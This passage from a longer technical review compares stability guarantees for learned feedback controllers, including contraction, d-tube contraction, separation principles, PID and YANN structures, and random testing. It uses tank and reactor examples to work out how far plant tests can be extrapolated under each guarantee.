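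Engineers prevent this with anti-windup, which reduces the accumulated error whenever the request exceeds what the valve can deliver. If the controller subtracts half the excess at each step, the gap of 3 becomes 1.5, then 0.75. Anti-windup makes the two accumulators converge, but it can't make two tank levels converge while both tanks receive the same flow.

A plant with several steady states can be a more serious obstacle. A reactor whose reaction releases heat may run either cold or hot with the same feed and cooling. A simple equation with this behaviour is

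ẋ = x − x³ + u

where x is the temperature relative to a midpoint and u is the heating or cooling. With u = 0, the reactor can settle at −1 or at 1.

If u must stay between −0.3 and 0.3, no controller can bring together a reactor that starts at −1 and one that starts at 1. At x = −0.58, the term x − x³ is about −0.385, so the temperature falls even at full heating. The first reactor therefore stays below −0.58, and by symmetry the second stays above 0.58. A heater with a limit of 0.5 could bring them together, so whether it is possible depends on the equipment as well as the reaction.

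### Contraction inside a region

A designer can still prove contraction for part of the state space. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) defines contraction on a positively invariant set, which trajectories never leave once inside. The contraction inequality must hold for every pair of starting states in that set.

In the tank with the limited valve, the set of errors from −2 to 2 qualifies if the inflow d stays between −1 and 1. The valve is not saturated in this region, so the gap between two errors halves at every step. The error also stays in the region, because an error of 2 becomes 1 + d at the next step, which is at most 2 if d is at most 1. The lower bound follows by symmetry.

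As with any regional proof, checking the slope is not enough if a disturbance can push the error out of the region. With an inflow of 1.5, an error of 2 keeps rising by 0.5 per step.

The shape of the region also matters. In the reactor, temperatures above 0.7 form an invariant region for every input within the limit, and two trajectories there approach each other at a rate of at least 0.47 per unit of time. The same is true of temperatures below −0.7. But the two regions together are not contracting, because a hot trajectory and a cold one never converge. The slope argument applies along the straight line between two states, so the whole line has to lie inside the region.

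Inside a proven region, an engineer can extrapolate from tests as in any contracting loop. In the tank, the response to one inflow predicts, to within 0.2, the response to any other inflow that stays within 0.1 of it. Both inflows must stay within the limit of 1, and both trajectories must start in the region. A setpoint change of 3 puts the tracking error at 3, so this proof does not cover it. Similarly, tests on the hot reactor do not show how it will behave in a cold start.

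Defenders of full contraction can reply that a regional proof fails during an unusually large disturbance, when engineers need it most. Barbara and colleagues argue that learned controllers need incremental guarantees because they have to work over a wide range of conditions, some of which may not appear in the training data. This is a good reason to make the region as large as possible, but global contraction is not a reasonable requirement for the tank, because an inflow of 1.5 exceeds what the valve can remove and the level would rise under any policy.

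### Convergent systems and incrementally stable systems

The tank with the limited valve still behaves predictably outside the region from −2 to 2. If the inflow stays between −0.5 and 0.5, any error outside that region shrinks by at least 0.5 per step until it enters the region, where all trajectories merge. Each inflow signal therefore leads to one steady response, whatever the starting level, which makes the loop convergent in Pavlov and van de Wouw's sense.

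However, the loop is not incrementally stable over all errors. The difference lies in which distance determines how quickly trajectories approach:

- In a convergent system, the limit depends on how far a trajectory is from the steady response.
- In an incrementally stable system, the limit depends only on how far two trajectories are from each other.

With no inflow, errors of 1,000 and 998 stay 2 apart for 996 steps, while errors of 2 and 0 are 1 apart after one step. Trajectories can start arbitrarily far away, so a gap of 2 can last arbitrarily long, and no limit that shrinks to zero over time and depends only on the starting gap can cover every case.

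Tran and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two trajectories of a convergent system separate before they meet. Each trajectory spirals towards the steady response. At each step, a trajectory at distance r from that response turns through r radians and halves its distance. Two trajectories that start on the same side, at distances of 100 and 103.14, are 3.14 apart. After one step, their angles differ by half a turn, so they are on opposite sides and about 102 apart.

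A system can also be incrementally stable without being convergent. In another of their examples, the gap between any two trajectories halves at every step, but all the trajectories drift towards minus infinity. The system is not convergent because convergence requires a bounded steady response.

The two properties coincide on closed, bounded and invariant sets, so the tank with the limited valve is incrementally stable on any such set, but the constants may be poor. With inflows of at most 0.5, errors between −10 and 10 contract with α = 0.9 and K = 5.4. For errors between −100 and 100, both valves can stay saturated for nearly 200 steps, so the same α requires a K of about 930 million, which makes the guarantee correct but useless for prediction.

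Convergence lets an engineer extrapolate final values but not settling times. A constant inflow of 0.4 produces a steady error of 0.8 from every starting level. The error comes within 5 per cent of its final value in 5 steps after a setpoint change of 2, 19 steps after a change of 20, and 95 steps after a change of 100.

Convergence also gives no general rule for when to stop a test. Another system from Tran and colleagues is

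x(t+1) = x(t)/√(x(t)² + 1)

Every trajectory goes to zero, but more slowly than exponentially. From a start of 1, x is still 0.1 after 99 steps and is changing by only 0.0005 per step, so the remaining distance is about 200 times the last change. In a loop with a proven contraction rate of 0.8, it would be at most 4 times the last change. This is a strong argument for proving an exponential rate wherever the plant allows it.

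### A loop that does not contract although its parts do

Valve limits are physical, but a loop can also lose contraction because of how its parts interact. Barbara and colleagues give a small example using the Youla structure, in which a learned part reacts only to the observer's prediction errors. With the setpoint at zero, the plant and observer are

x(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t)

x̂(t+1) = 0.5·|x̂(t)| + u(t)

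where w is a disturbance that the observer does not receive. The prediction error is s = x − x̂, and the Youla parameter sets the action

u = min(2.5 − 5·s, 0)

The plant and the observer each at least halve the gap between two of their trajectories at every step. The plant needs no base controller because it already contracts. The Youla parameter has no memory and has a Lipschitz constant of 5. Each part therefore meets the usual requirements. With a constant disturbance of 2, the loop does this:

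| Starting states | x at successive time steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, x̂ = −1 | 0, −0.50, −2.75, −0.38, −2.19, −0.97 | settles at −1.44 |
| x = −1, x̂ = 0 | −1, 2.50, −6.75, −8.38, 6.19, −1.47 | repeats 6.31, −0.92, −9.33 |

In the second test, a disturbance of 2 makes the output swing over a range of more than 15. An engineer who ran only the first test would expect a steady output of −1.44 after any disturbance of 2.

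The cause is the absolute value. In a linear plant with 0.5·x in its place, the next prediction error would be 0.5·s + w, which does not depend on the action. Here it is

s(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| − 0.5·|x̂(t)| + w(t)

If x and x̂ are both positive, this equals 2 + 0.5·s. If both are negative, it equals 2 − 0.5·s. For example, a prediction error of 1.71 is followed by 2.86 in the first case and 1.14 in the second. Past actions determine the signs of x and x̂, so they affect later prediction errors, which determine the next actions. The Youla structure is supposed to avoid this feedback loop, and the factor of 5 makes the loop strong enough to sustain an oscillation.

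Tests with small disturbances would not reveal the problem. If w never exceeds 0.25 in magnitude, the prediction error eventually stays within 0.5, where the Youla parameter produces no action. The loop then contracts like the plant alone, and under a constant disturbance of 0.2 the output settles at 0.4 from every initial state.

Defenders of full contraction can repair this loop in two ways. The first is to use a better observer. Because the example assumes that the sensor measures x exactly, the observer can predict from the last measured x, as in the tank loop, instead of from its own estimate. The output then settles at −3.67 from every start. This repair is not available if the sensor is noisy or does not measure the whole state.

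The other is to limit the Youla parameter. In this loop, the small-gain condition guarantees contraction if the parameter's Lipschitz constant is below 0.25, a twentieth of the value in the example. Contraction then holds for every disturbance, but the learned part can react only weakly.

### Smooth responses to known inputs only

Even without a repair, the example loop does not diverge. The plant and observer receive the same action, so an action cannot drive them far apart. At each step, the prediction error is at most half its previous size plus the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance never exceeds D, the prediction error ends up no larger than 2·D, regardless of the Youla parameter. The extra action is then at most 10·D, and the output ends up within 22·D of where it would have been with no disturbance. In the oscillation above, D is 2 and the output reaches 9.33, which is within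 the limit of 44.

Barbara and colleagues call the general property d-tube contraction, where d stands for the unknown disturbances. Any two trajectories with the same known inputs and the same disturbances satisfy

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ κ·α^t + γ·(largest |d| so far)

Here x includes the states of the controller and observer, and κ depends on the two starting states. The first term decays to zero but the second does not, so the two trajectories may stay apart for as long as the disturbance lasts. The team proves this for every contracting and Lipschitz Youla parameter, provided the base controller and observer meet the requirements of a Youla-REN.

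The property is weaker than contraction but stronger than finite gain. If there is no disturbance and the observer starts with the correct state, the loop contracts and responds smoothly to the setpoint. If there is no disturbance but the observer starts with the wrong state, trajectories still converge exponentially, but the bound on the distance between them includes the initial estimation errors, so two trajectories that start close together may move apart before converging.

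How much an engineer can learn from a plant test depends on whether the observer receives the input being tested. The observer receives the setpoint, so an engineer can extrapolate from setpoint steps with an uncertainty proportional to the largest unknown disturbance. An engineer learns much less from testing a disturbance that the observer does not receive, because although the guarantee limits the size of the response, the same disturbance may produce a different steady response from another starting state.

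A sensor can measure a disturbance that would otherwise be unknown. If a flow meter measures the disturbance of 2 in the example and sends it to the observer, the prediction error goes to zero, the Youla parameter stops acting, and the output settles at 4 from every initial state. This output is farther from zero than the −1.44 of the first test, but one test is now enough to predict it.

Barbara and colleagues also trained a Youla-REN on a nonlinear plant with three states, two of them measured by noisy sensors. They penalised only the control action, with a heavy extra penalty above a threshold. Doing nothing minimises this penalty but makes the loop unstable. The trained controller had a much lower penalty than the base controller, and the loop remained stable. The experiment shows that the weaker guarantee can prevent instability even when the training objective rewards it. It did not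 test whether different initial states lead to the same response under the same disturbance.

A defender of full contraction would object that real plants always have unknown disturbances, and that operators test controllers largely to see how they handle such disturbances. For a common type of observer, the Youla structure includes every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, but also some that achieve only the d-tube property, and training may select either kind. A designer who wants full contraction has to add a constraint such as the small-gain condition.

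### Combining a controller and an observer designed separately

For linear plants, the separation principle lets engineers design a controller as if it could measure every state, design an observer separately, and connect the two. The combined loop is stable if each design is stable. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear plants in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026). They assume that the plant would contract at rate c_K if the controller received the true state, and that the observer contracts at rate c_O for all actions and measurements. The observer must also match the plant's equation.

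Under these conditions, the combined loop has one steady state, and every trajectory approaches it exponentially. The true state satisfies the observer's equation with the same actions and measurements, so the true state and the estimate are two trajectories of one contracting system. They converge whatever the controller does, and the estimation error acts on the plant as a disturbance that decays to zero.

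If the plant starts at its steady state x\* and the estimate is wrong by E, then

|x(t) − x\*| ≤ ℓ·E·(e^(−c_O·t) − e^(−c_K·t))/(c_K − c_O)

where ℓ describes how strongly an estimation error affects the plant through the controller. With c_K = 1, c_O = 2, ℓ = 3 and E = 1, the state moves at most 0.75 away from x\* before the limit starts to fall. Many earlier results required an observer much faster than the plant, which can cause large temporary deviations. The new theorem has no such requirement, and it also covers plants that are unstable without control.

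However, the combined loop need not be contracting. The theorem compares each trajectory with the steady state rather than with every other trajectory, and it excludes unknown disturbances. It therefore does not conflict with the example from Barbara and colleagues, in which all trajectories converge when the disturbance is zero.

The same work adds an integral term for plants modelled by a firing-rate network, a type of recurrent neural network with the equation

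ẋ = −x + Ψ(W·x + B·u)

where Ψ is the activation function. The integral term changes the action at a rate proportional to the tracking error, multiplied by a small gain ε. If ε is small enough, the rest of the loop stays close to its steady state for the current action while the integral term slowly moves that steady state towards the setpoint. An earlier version, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, proved tracking for plants that already contract without control. The later one covers unstable plants, proves exponential convergence and gives explicit limits on ε.

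These limits can be stricter than stability requires. For the linear plant ẋ = −x + u with the integral term u̇ = ε·(r − x), the condition requires ε to be below 0.5, although this loop is stable for every positive ε.

The proof also requires that some constant action can hold the plant at the setpoint, and that the slope of the activation function never falls below some positive number δ. The second requirement excludes saturation, where the slope is zero. In both papers, the team tested the method on a simulated two-tank system with a network of eight tanh neurons, and the output followed a series of setpoint steps. But the slope of tanh approaches zero for large inputs, so no single δ works for all inputs. For this network, the guarantee can hold only over a limited range of inputs, and a designer would have to prove that the loop stays within that range.

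An engineer can use these results to extrapolate the final value of a setpoint step. If the model is correct and the conditions hold, the output reaches any setpoint the plant can hold, from any starting state. Defenders of full contraction can object that this covers only half of the usual tests, because engineers also have to test steps in the disturbance.

An extension of the separation theorem to model errors partly meets this objection, since a constant disturbance is equivalent to a wrong constant in the model. With the same rates and ℓ = 3, an unknown disturbance of 0.1 that acts directly on the state leaves an estimation error of at most 0.05, and the state ends up within 0.15 of the steady state for that disturbance. As with d-tube contraction, this bounds the state's distance from its steady value but does not guarantee that the state settles there.

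## The case for simple controller structure and direct testing

Each guarantee so far requires the designer to supply something, such as a plant model, a base controller, an observer or a region small enough to check. Some process-control researchers instead give the learned policy a structure that engineers already know, so that experience with ordinary controllers still applies, or leave the network unconstrained and test it in many random runs.

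### A PID controller whose gains a network sets

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, end the policy with a PID formula. A small network reads the current and recent measurements and setpoints and outputs a proportional gain K, an integral time τ_i and a derivative time τ_d. The PID layer then changes the action by

Δu = K·(Δe + e·h/τ_i + τ_d·Δ²e/h)

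where e is the error, Δe its latest change, Δ²e the change in Δe, and h the length of a time step. Because the formula sets the change in the action and not the action itself, a sudden jump in the gains does not make the valve jump.

The formula also helps at setpoints that training never included. An ordinary policy network outputs the action directly and has to learn the right steady action for every setpoint. The PID layer's integral term produces that action automatically, provided that the loop settles, K is not zero and the valve is not at its limit.

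Bloor and colleagues tested the method, control-informed reinforcement learning (CIRL), on a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, and B into a by-product. One PID loop adjusts the cooling-jacket temperature to control the concentration of B, and another adjusts the inlet flow to control the volume. The baselines were a larger network without the PID layer and an ordinary PID controller with fixed gains. CIRL trained on nine setpoints for B, from 0.1 to 0.86 mol/m³. The table gives the test rewards, where values nearer zero are better:

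| Test | CIRL | Network without PID | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75 | −1.33 | −2.08 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured step in feed concentration | −1.38 | −1.76 | not reported |
| Setpoints 0.45 and 0.88 | −4.04 | not reported | −6.81 |
| The same, after CIRL trained on 0.88 too | −2.07 | not reported | −6.81 |

In the first test, the setpoint of 0.075 lay outside the training range. CIRL tracked it, but the network without PID tracked it poorly. The feed disturbance lay between values used in training, so the disturbance test measured interpolation.

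At a setpoint of 0.88, both CIRL and the fixed PID controller became unstable. Heating the reactor produces more B until the jacket temperature reaches about 390 K, above which the second reaction consumes B so quickly that heating produces less. The PID correction then has the wrong sign and moves B away from the setpoint. CIRL recovered only after it had trained on this setpoint and learned to lower its proportional gain.

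The failed setpoint was 0.02 above the training range, while the successful one was 0.025 below it, so distance from the training data did not predict whether the controller would work. A chemist could have predicted the reversal from the reactions, but not from the good result at 0.075. The controller's familiar structure did make the fault easy to diagnose, because the recorded gains showed that K had stayed large and positive.

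The study contains no stability proof and covers only one simulated plant. Bloor and colleagues expect performance to degrade far from the training setpoints, and they call the benefit over fixed PID in the first test marginal. They did not compare CIRL with a constrained general network such as a Youla-REN, so the results don't show that structure works better than constraints. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a review from a few months later, still lists generalisability and uncertainty among the field's challenges.

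The idea has at least been tried on hardware. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026), a network learned to set PID gains in a simulator and then steered a physical robot.

### Why variable gains can destabilise a loop

A PID controller with gains set by a network is still a nonlinear policy. In the tank loop, a proportional controller with a variable gain is π(e) = −k(e)·e. The two-slope policy that made the tank diverge has this form, with a gain of 0.5 for errors up to 1, about 1.8 at an error of 3, 2 at 4 and 2.1 at 5. Any continuous policy that outputs zero at zero error and has a finite slope there can be written this way, so the structure alone rules out very little.

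A designer can limit the gain to values that would each stabilise the loop if held constant. If k(e) stays between 0.2 and 1.8 and there is no inflow, the error shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, from any start. This guarantee is useful, but it can fail when there is an inflow. Suppose a simple lookup table sets the gain to 0.2 for errors up to 1 and 1.8 for larger ones. With a constant inflow of 1, the error ends up cycling indefinitely through about −0.29, 0.77 and 1.61. Neither gain is in use at the error where it would balance the inflow, which is 5 for the low gain and about 0.56 for the high gain.

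In a loop with several state variables, switching between controllers can cause instability even without a disturbance. Suppose one controller turns the state (x₁, x₂) into (2·x₂, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2·x₁). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. If they alternate, the state can go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling in magnitude at each step.

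*Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) addresses this problem by restricting the learning program to a table of stabilising gains and holding each choice for a fixed number of steps. In the two-state example, holding each controller for two steps would be enough. In the tank with an inflow, the same hold would make the cycle larger, because the error would have more time to climb towards 5.

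*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) derives conditions on the controllers' gains that keep the loop stable through any number of updates. It guarantees a form of finite gain, which does not ensure that the loop settles under a constant disturbance.

Variable gains can also hide instability. In a simulation from *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), a program continually adjusted a servo's gains. When the researchers froze the gains after 25 seconds and added a constant load, the response diverged. They then added stability constraints to the method, which is some evidence against relying on the PID structure alone.

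Fixed gains avoid these problems. Bloor and colleagues describe earlier work by Lawrence and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tunes an ordinary PID controller that runs on existing hardware. Such a controller is linear, so any remaining nonlinearity comes from the plant, but that can still cause failure. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026), a PID controller with learned gains stabilises an example plant near the setpoint, where even the slowest-decaying deviation shrinks by about 9 per cent per step. When the loop starts at an error of −3, however, it diverges because a quadratic term in the plant outgrows the linear correction.

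### Starting from a linear control law

A learned policy can also start as a controller that engineers already trust. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly calculates the actions that minimise a predicted cost over the next few time steps while respecting the plant's limits. If the plant model is linear, a program can solve this problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into regions, and in region i the action is

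u = K_i·x + r_i

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, build a network that reproduces this law exactly and then add trainable units. These units start in pairs with opposite weights, so their effects cancel for every input until training changes the weights. The policy therefore starts as the linear controller and avoids random exploration that could be dangerous on a real plant.

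In one test, a simulated reactor had to stay below 480 K to prevent a runaway reaction. The YANN policy never exceeded this limit during training, whereas one run of a standard algorithm exceeded it once and another run exceeded it nine times. The YANN policy's average test cost was 94.3 before training and 92.2 afterwards, compared with 664 and 604 for the trained standard policies. Nearly all of its advantage came from the linear law, so this result is better evidence for the simple controller than for the learning.

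Braniff and Tian (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks*, extend the comparison to three simulated process plants. The benchmark is nonlinear MPC with a perfect plant model. The table gives the total cost, where lower is better:

| Plant | Nonlinear MPC | YANN policy | Best standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor, 2 states | 1.77 | 1.79 | 4.40 |
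| Four connected tanks, 4 states | 588 | 1,075 | 1,025 |
| Extraction column, 10 states | 43.1 | 57.1 | 2,148 |

On the reactor and the column, the standard algorithms trained for four times as many episodes. On the four tanks, the best of them had a slightly lower cost than the YANN policy, but its steady-state error was nearly 12 times as large. The standard algorithms also sometimes drove the tanks to operating points from which training failed, which never happened with the YANN policy.

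These are good results for a method that needs only a linear model, but they provide little evidence about extrapolation, because each plant had to hold a single operating point. The stability guarantee applies only to the linear model and only before training starts. After that, Braniff and Tian rely on small updates and describe their confidence as heuristic. The 2025 pendulum test shows how limited the initial guarantee can be. The untrained policy had a cost below 2 in eight of the ten test episodes and about 1,350 in the other two. Training reduced those two costs to about 127.

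### What random tests can establish

Direct testing requires no particular controller structure. If a policy fails in a random run with probability p, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is 0.049, so 300 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. At the same confidence, the upper limit on p after N runs without a failure is about 3/N. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 3,000 such runs for a limit of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and 4,600 for the same limit at 99 per cent.

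The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network, so 300 runs support the same 1 per cent limit for a ten-state quadrotor as for a tank. The number of cells in a regional contraction check does depend on the number of states. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore presents statistical verification as a tractable alternative to model-based proofs. Its method can also give an upper limit on the size of an error. For example, if an engineer records the largest error in each of 99 random runs, the error in the next run will stay within the largest of those 99 values with a probability of at least 99 per cent (averaged over possible sets of 99 runs).

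*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) states that the calculation is valid only if the tests were not used to design the policy. An engineer who retrains a policy after a failure has to test it on new runs. If one of 300 runs fails and the engineer keeps the policy, the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Picking the best of several policies also requires more tests, since a bad policy may pass by luck. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) shows that the number of tests needed per policy grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, about 760 runs each are enough for the 1 per cent limit.

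Ladkin and Littlewood add that the engineer must detect every failure. In a control loop, that includes the slow instabilities that short runs miss.

They also insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. One of their examples is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Its operating record may contain thousands of successes and no instance of that combination, but the software will fail whenever a new application produces it.

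The two-slope tank policy has the same weakness. Suppose one setpoint change in 1,000 is a step of 4 or more, which the policy can't handle. Then 300 random tests have a 74 per cent chance of all passing. If they do, the engineer correctly concludes that fewer than 1 per cent of changes fail. But at 20 changes a day, the tank still fails about once every 50 days. If a new production plan makes steps of 5 routine, the loop diverges on every one.

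The engineer would need about 22,000 runs without a failure to support a limit of one failure a year at 20 changes a day. Even 300 two-hour tests would occupy a real plant for 25 days without a break. An incremental bound could reduce the number of tests by letting each one cover nearby conditions too. Without such a bound, engineers have to run most of the tests in a simulator.

### Simulated tests and certificates both depend on a model

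A simulator can be wrong in the same way in every run, and running more simulated tests would not reveal the error. Suppose the policy in the tank loop is −1.5·e. In the simulator, each error is −0.5 times the previous one, so every test passes. If the real valve delivers 40 per cent more flow than the simulated one, each error is −1.1 times the previous one, and the real tank diverges after any disturbance.

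Errors of this kind are plausible in chemical plants. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Temperature Control of Lab-Scale Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* (George, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited accuracy of physics-based reactor models to strongly nonlinear reaction rates, measurement noise, transport delays and fluctuating feed. The researchers fitted a model to pilot-plant data instead. The Bayesian framework goes further by drawing its test scenarios from a distribution of plants consistent with the data. The resulting failure limit accounts for uncertainty about the plant, but holds only if the real plant behaves like a draw from that distribution.

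Advocates of testing can reply that certificates depend on a model too. The policy −1.5·e provably makes the modelled tank contract at a rate of 0.5, but the 40 per cent valve error invalidates that proof just as it invalidates the simulated tests. Braniff and Tian make a similar objection to certificates based on Lyapunov and barrier functions, which prove stability or safety but rely on accurate models. A Lipschitz bound on the policy alone doesn't need a model of the tank, but it doesn't show that the loop is stable.

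This reply is right about the dependence, but a certificate can cover a range of models. If the valve's flow is within 20 per cent of the modelled value, the policy's effective slope lies between −1.8 and −1.2, so the tank contracts at a rate of 0.8 or better throughout that range. Random simulations over the same range can only bound the failure rate, and in a plant with many uncertain parameters they could miss a rare combination of values that causes a failure.

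Neither method can confirm that the real valve is within the assumed range, but a test on the real tank can. With the 40 per cent error, a setpoint change that starts the tracking error at 1 takes it to −1.1 and then 1.21, so the operator sees the problem within a few time steps. One small test is enough here because both the policy and the tank are linear.

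## How far plant tests can be extrapolated under each guarantee

An engineer who extrapolates from a step test usually concludes that the loop will also settle in untested conditions and that its response there will have a predictable shape. One complete test supports both conclusions if the loop is linear. In a contracting loop, the proof establishes that the loop will settle without any need for a test, but the shape of the response is predictable only near tested inputs. The tank numbers in this section are illustrations calculated from the loop's equation.

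### Whether the loop settles

Before building the tank, an engineer can conclude from a proven contraction rate of 0.8 that the error will settle under every constant inflow, provided the plant matches the model used in the proof.

Neither a Lipschitz bound on the policy nor finite gain supports this conclusion. Verhoek, Koelewijn and colleagues explain in *Convex Incremental Dissipativity Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) that an ordinary energy-based proof depends on the chosen equilibrium. An engineer using such a proof would therefore need a new one for each constant inflow.

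Contraction makes trajectories approach each other, but they settle at a constant value only if the loop does not change over time. Suppose the tank's policy is −0.5·e, the inflow is 1, and a faulty valve alternately delivers 10 per cent too little and 10 per cent too much. The trajectories still converge to one another, but the error then alternates between 1.93 and 2.06. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, prove that loops passing their incremental test can behave this way even without an external input. They add that if one trajectory converges to a point, every other trajectory converges to the same point, so one successful test is enough to show convergence from every starting state.

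### How many tests the shape of the response needs

An engineer can use a recorded response to predict the response to any inflow that stays within D of the tested one, with an error of at most 5·D. For an error of at most 0.5, D can be at most 0.1, so each test covers a band of inflows 0.2 wide. Covering all constant inflows from −10 to 10 takes 100 tests, at −9.9, −9.7 and so on. A linear loop needs only one test, because the engineer can scale the result.

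The table compares the guarantees on this task. The engineer knows the tank's equation but not the policy's formula.

| What the engineer knows | Does the loop settle? | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The loop is linear | one test shows it | 1 |
| Linear core of 0.5 and a nonlinear part with Lipschitz constant 0.1 | proven | 10 |
| Contraction at a rate of 0.8 | proven | 100 |
| Policy has a Lipschitz bound of 0.5 | unknown | about 133,000 for a 20-step run |
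| Finite gain | unknown | no number is enough |

The number in the fourth row is so large because differences may grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After 20 steps, an inflow difference of D can change the error by about 6,650·D, and a longer run needs more tests. Finite gain does not limit the difference between responses to neighbouring inflows, so even a million tests would not settle what happens at the inflows between those tested.

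A regional proof also gives the number of tests that is enough, but only within its region. The tank with the limited valve contracts at a rate of 0.5 for inflows between −1 and 1, so four tests cover that range to within 0.5. Under d-tube contraction, no number of tests is enough for a disturbance that the observer does not receive.

Setpoint steps need fewer tests than inflows. In the tank, a setpoint step changes only the starting error, and contraction shrinks the gap between any two errors over time. Twenty tests are therefore enough to predict the error to within 0.5 at all times for any setpoint step from −10 to 10. For all of these setpoint steps, the error is below 0.44 after 14 time steps, so an engineer who only cares about later errors needs no tests.

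Inflows that change level need many more test runs. If the inflow takes m levels in succession, each between −10 and 10, a grid of tests needs about 100^m runs. Two levels need 10,000 runs, and three need a million, which would take 57 years at half an hour per run.

Contraction reduces the number of tests needed, because the effect of old levels on the loop fades. If each level lasts at least 34 steps, the levels before the previous one change the error by at most 0.05. The engineer then has to test only pairs of successive levels, which takes about 12,500 runs however many levels there are.

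### Getting more from each test

The count of 100 assumes the engineer uses only the contraction rate. An engineer who also knows that the policy removes 0.2 to 1.8 units per extra unit of error can infer that the final error rises by 0.56 to 5 units for each extra unit of inflow. This limits how far the curve of final errors can bend between two tests.

For the contracting policy with slopes of −0.5 and −0.2, tests at inflows of 0 and 10 give final errors of 0 and 48.5. This rise is close to the largest possible, 50, so the final error at any inflow in between is known to within 0.75. An engineer who always tests the middle of the most uncertain interval next needs 13 tests to know the final error at every inflow between −10 and 10 to within 0.5. The saving applies only to final values, and other policies could need more tests.

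If an engineer can measure the error and the inflow at every time step, each step of any test gives one value of e + π(e). Under inflows between −10 and 10, the error of a loop that starts at 0 stays between −50 and 50, and 400 values spaced 0.25 apart determine the function to within 0.1 over that range. A simulation based on these values predicts the response to any inflow pattern between −10 and 10 to within 0.5, however often the inflow changes.

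That is far better than 100^m runs, but it works because the tank has one state and the engineer can measure it. With two states, a grid of the same density has 160,000 points. The engineer would also have to steer the plant through the whole range, including errors that operators normally try to avoid.

### A small nonlinear part restores approximate superposition

Contraction alone allows responses that are far from linear. To get approximate superposition back, the designer also has to keep the loop close to a known linear one. Suppose the policy is −0.5·e + φ(e), where φ is the learned part, φ(0) = 0 and φ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. The tank then follows

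e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + φ(e(t)) + d(t)

The linear prediction ê leaves out φ:

ê(t+1) = 0.5·ê(t) + d(t)

Both start from the same error. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the deviation w = e − ê:

w(t+1) = 0.5·w(t) + φ(e(t))

If the largest error during the run is E, then φ(e) is never larger than 0.1·E. The deviation is therefore at most

0.1·E·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2·E

so the response stays within 20 per cent of its peak error from the linear prediction. For a core factor c between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant L, the limit is L/(1 − c) times the peak. An engineer who has only the linear prediction can use 25 per cent of the predicted peak instead.

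Some policies reach this limit exactly. With φ(e) = 0.1·|e|, an inflow of 2 produces a final error of 5, while the linear prediction is 4, so the deviation is 20 per cent of the final error. An inflow of −2 produces a final error of −3.33, so reversing the sign of the inflow changes the size of the error as well as its sign.

The same argument applies to the difference between two responses, because φ changes by at most 0.1 times the difference between two errors. An engineer can therefore predict a new response by taking a recorded one and adding the linear core's response to the change in inflow. If the inflow changes by D, the two errors differ by at most 2.5·D, and the corrected prediction is wrong by at most 20 per cent of that, or 0.5·D. Each test covers inflows within 1 on either side, so 10 tests cover the range from −10 to 10. Without the correction, covering that range would take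 50 tests.

Even a small φ can keep the error from settling. Suppose φ(e) is 0.1·e below 3.9 and −0.1·e above 4.1, with a straight line between. It never exceeds 10 per cent of the error, so the 20 per cent limit still holds. But its slope on the line is −4, and with an inflow of 2 the error alternates for ever between about 3.68 and 4.21 instead of settling at the predicted value of 4. This oscillation would be harmless in many tanks, but a test at a slightly different inflow might not show it.

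The controller that Wang and colleagues analysed has this structure. It steers a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another one, using a linear-quadratic regulator (a standard optimal linear controller) plus a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The calculation also allows each thruster's gain to be wrong by up to 5 per cent. The table gives the proven bounds on the incremental gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's position and velocity:

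| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Full calculation, with every neuron | 1.15 |
| Best version of the scalable method | 1.23 |
| Best small-gain calculation | 1.79 |

Suppose the spacecraft starts two runs from the same state under different thrust disturbances, and the root-mean-square difference between the disturbances over a run is D. By the first bound, the root-mean-square difference between the responses is at most 1.15·D.

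The number of tests for one disturbance level is proportional to the bound, so the small-gain result, which gives a looser bound, requires 56 per cent more tests than the full calculation. For four independent disturbance levels, it requires nearly six times as many.

The full calculation becomes impractical for large networks because its size grows with the number of neurons. In another example with 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of memory at 80 layers. The scalable method summarises the earlier layers with a Lipschitz calculation and keeps only the last two in full. Some versions handled 5,000 layers. The method is less conservative than the small-gain condition because it retains more of the interaction between the plant and the network.

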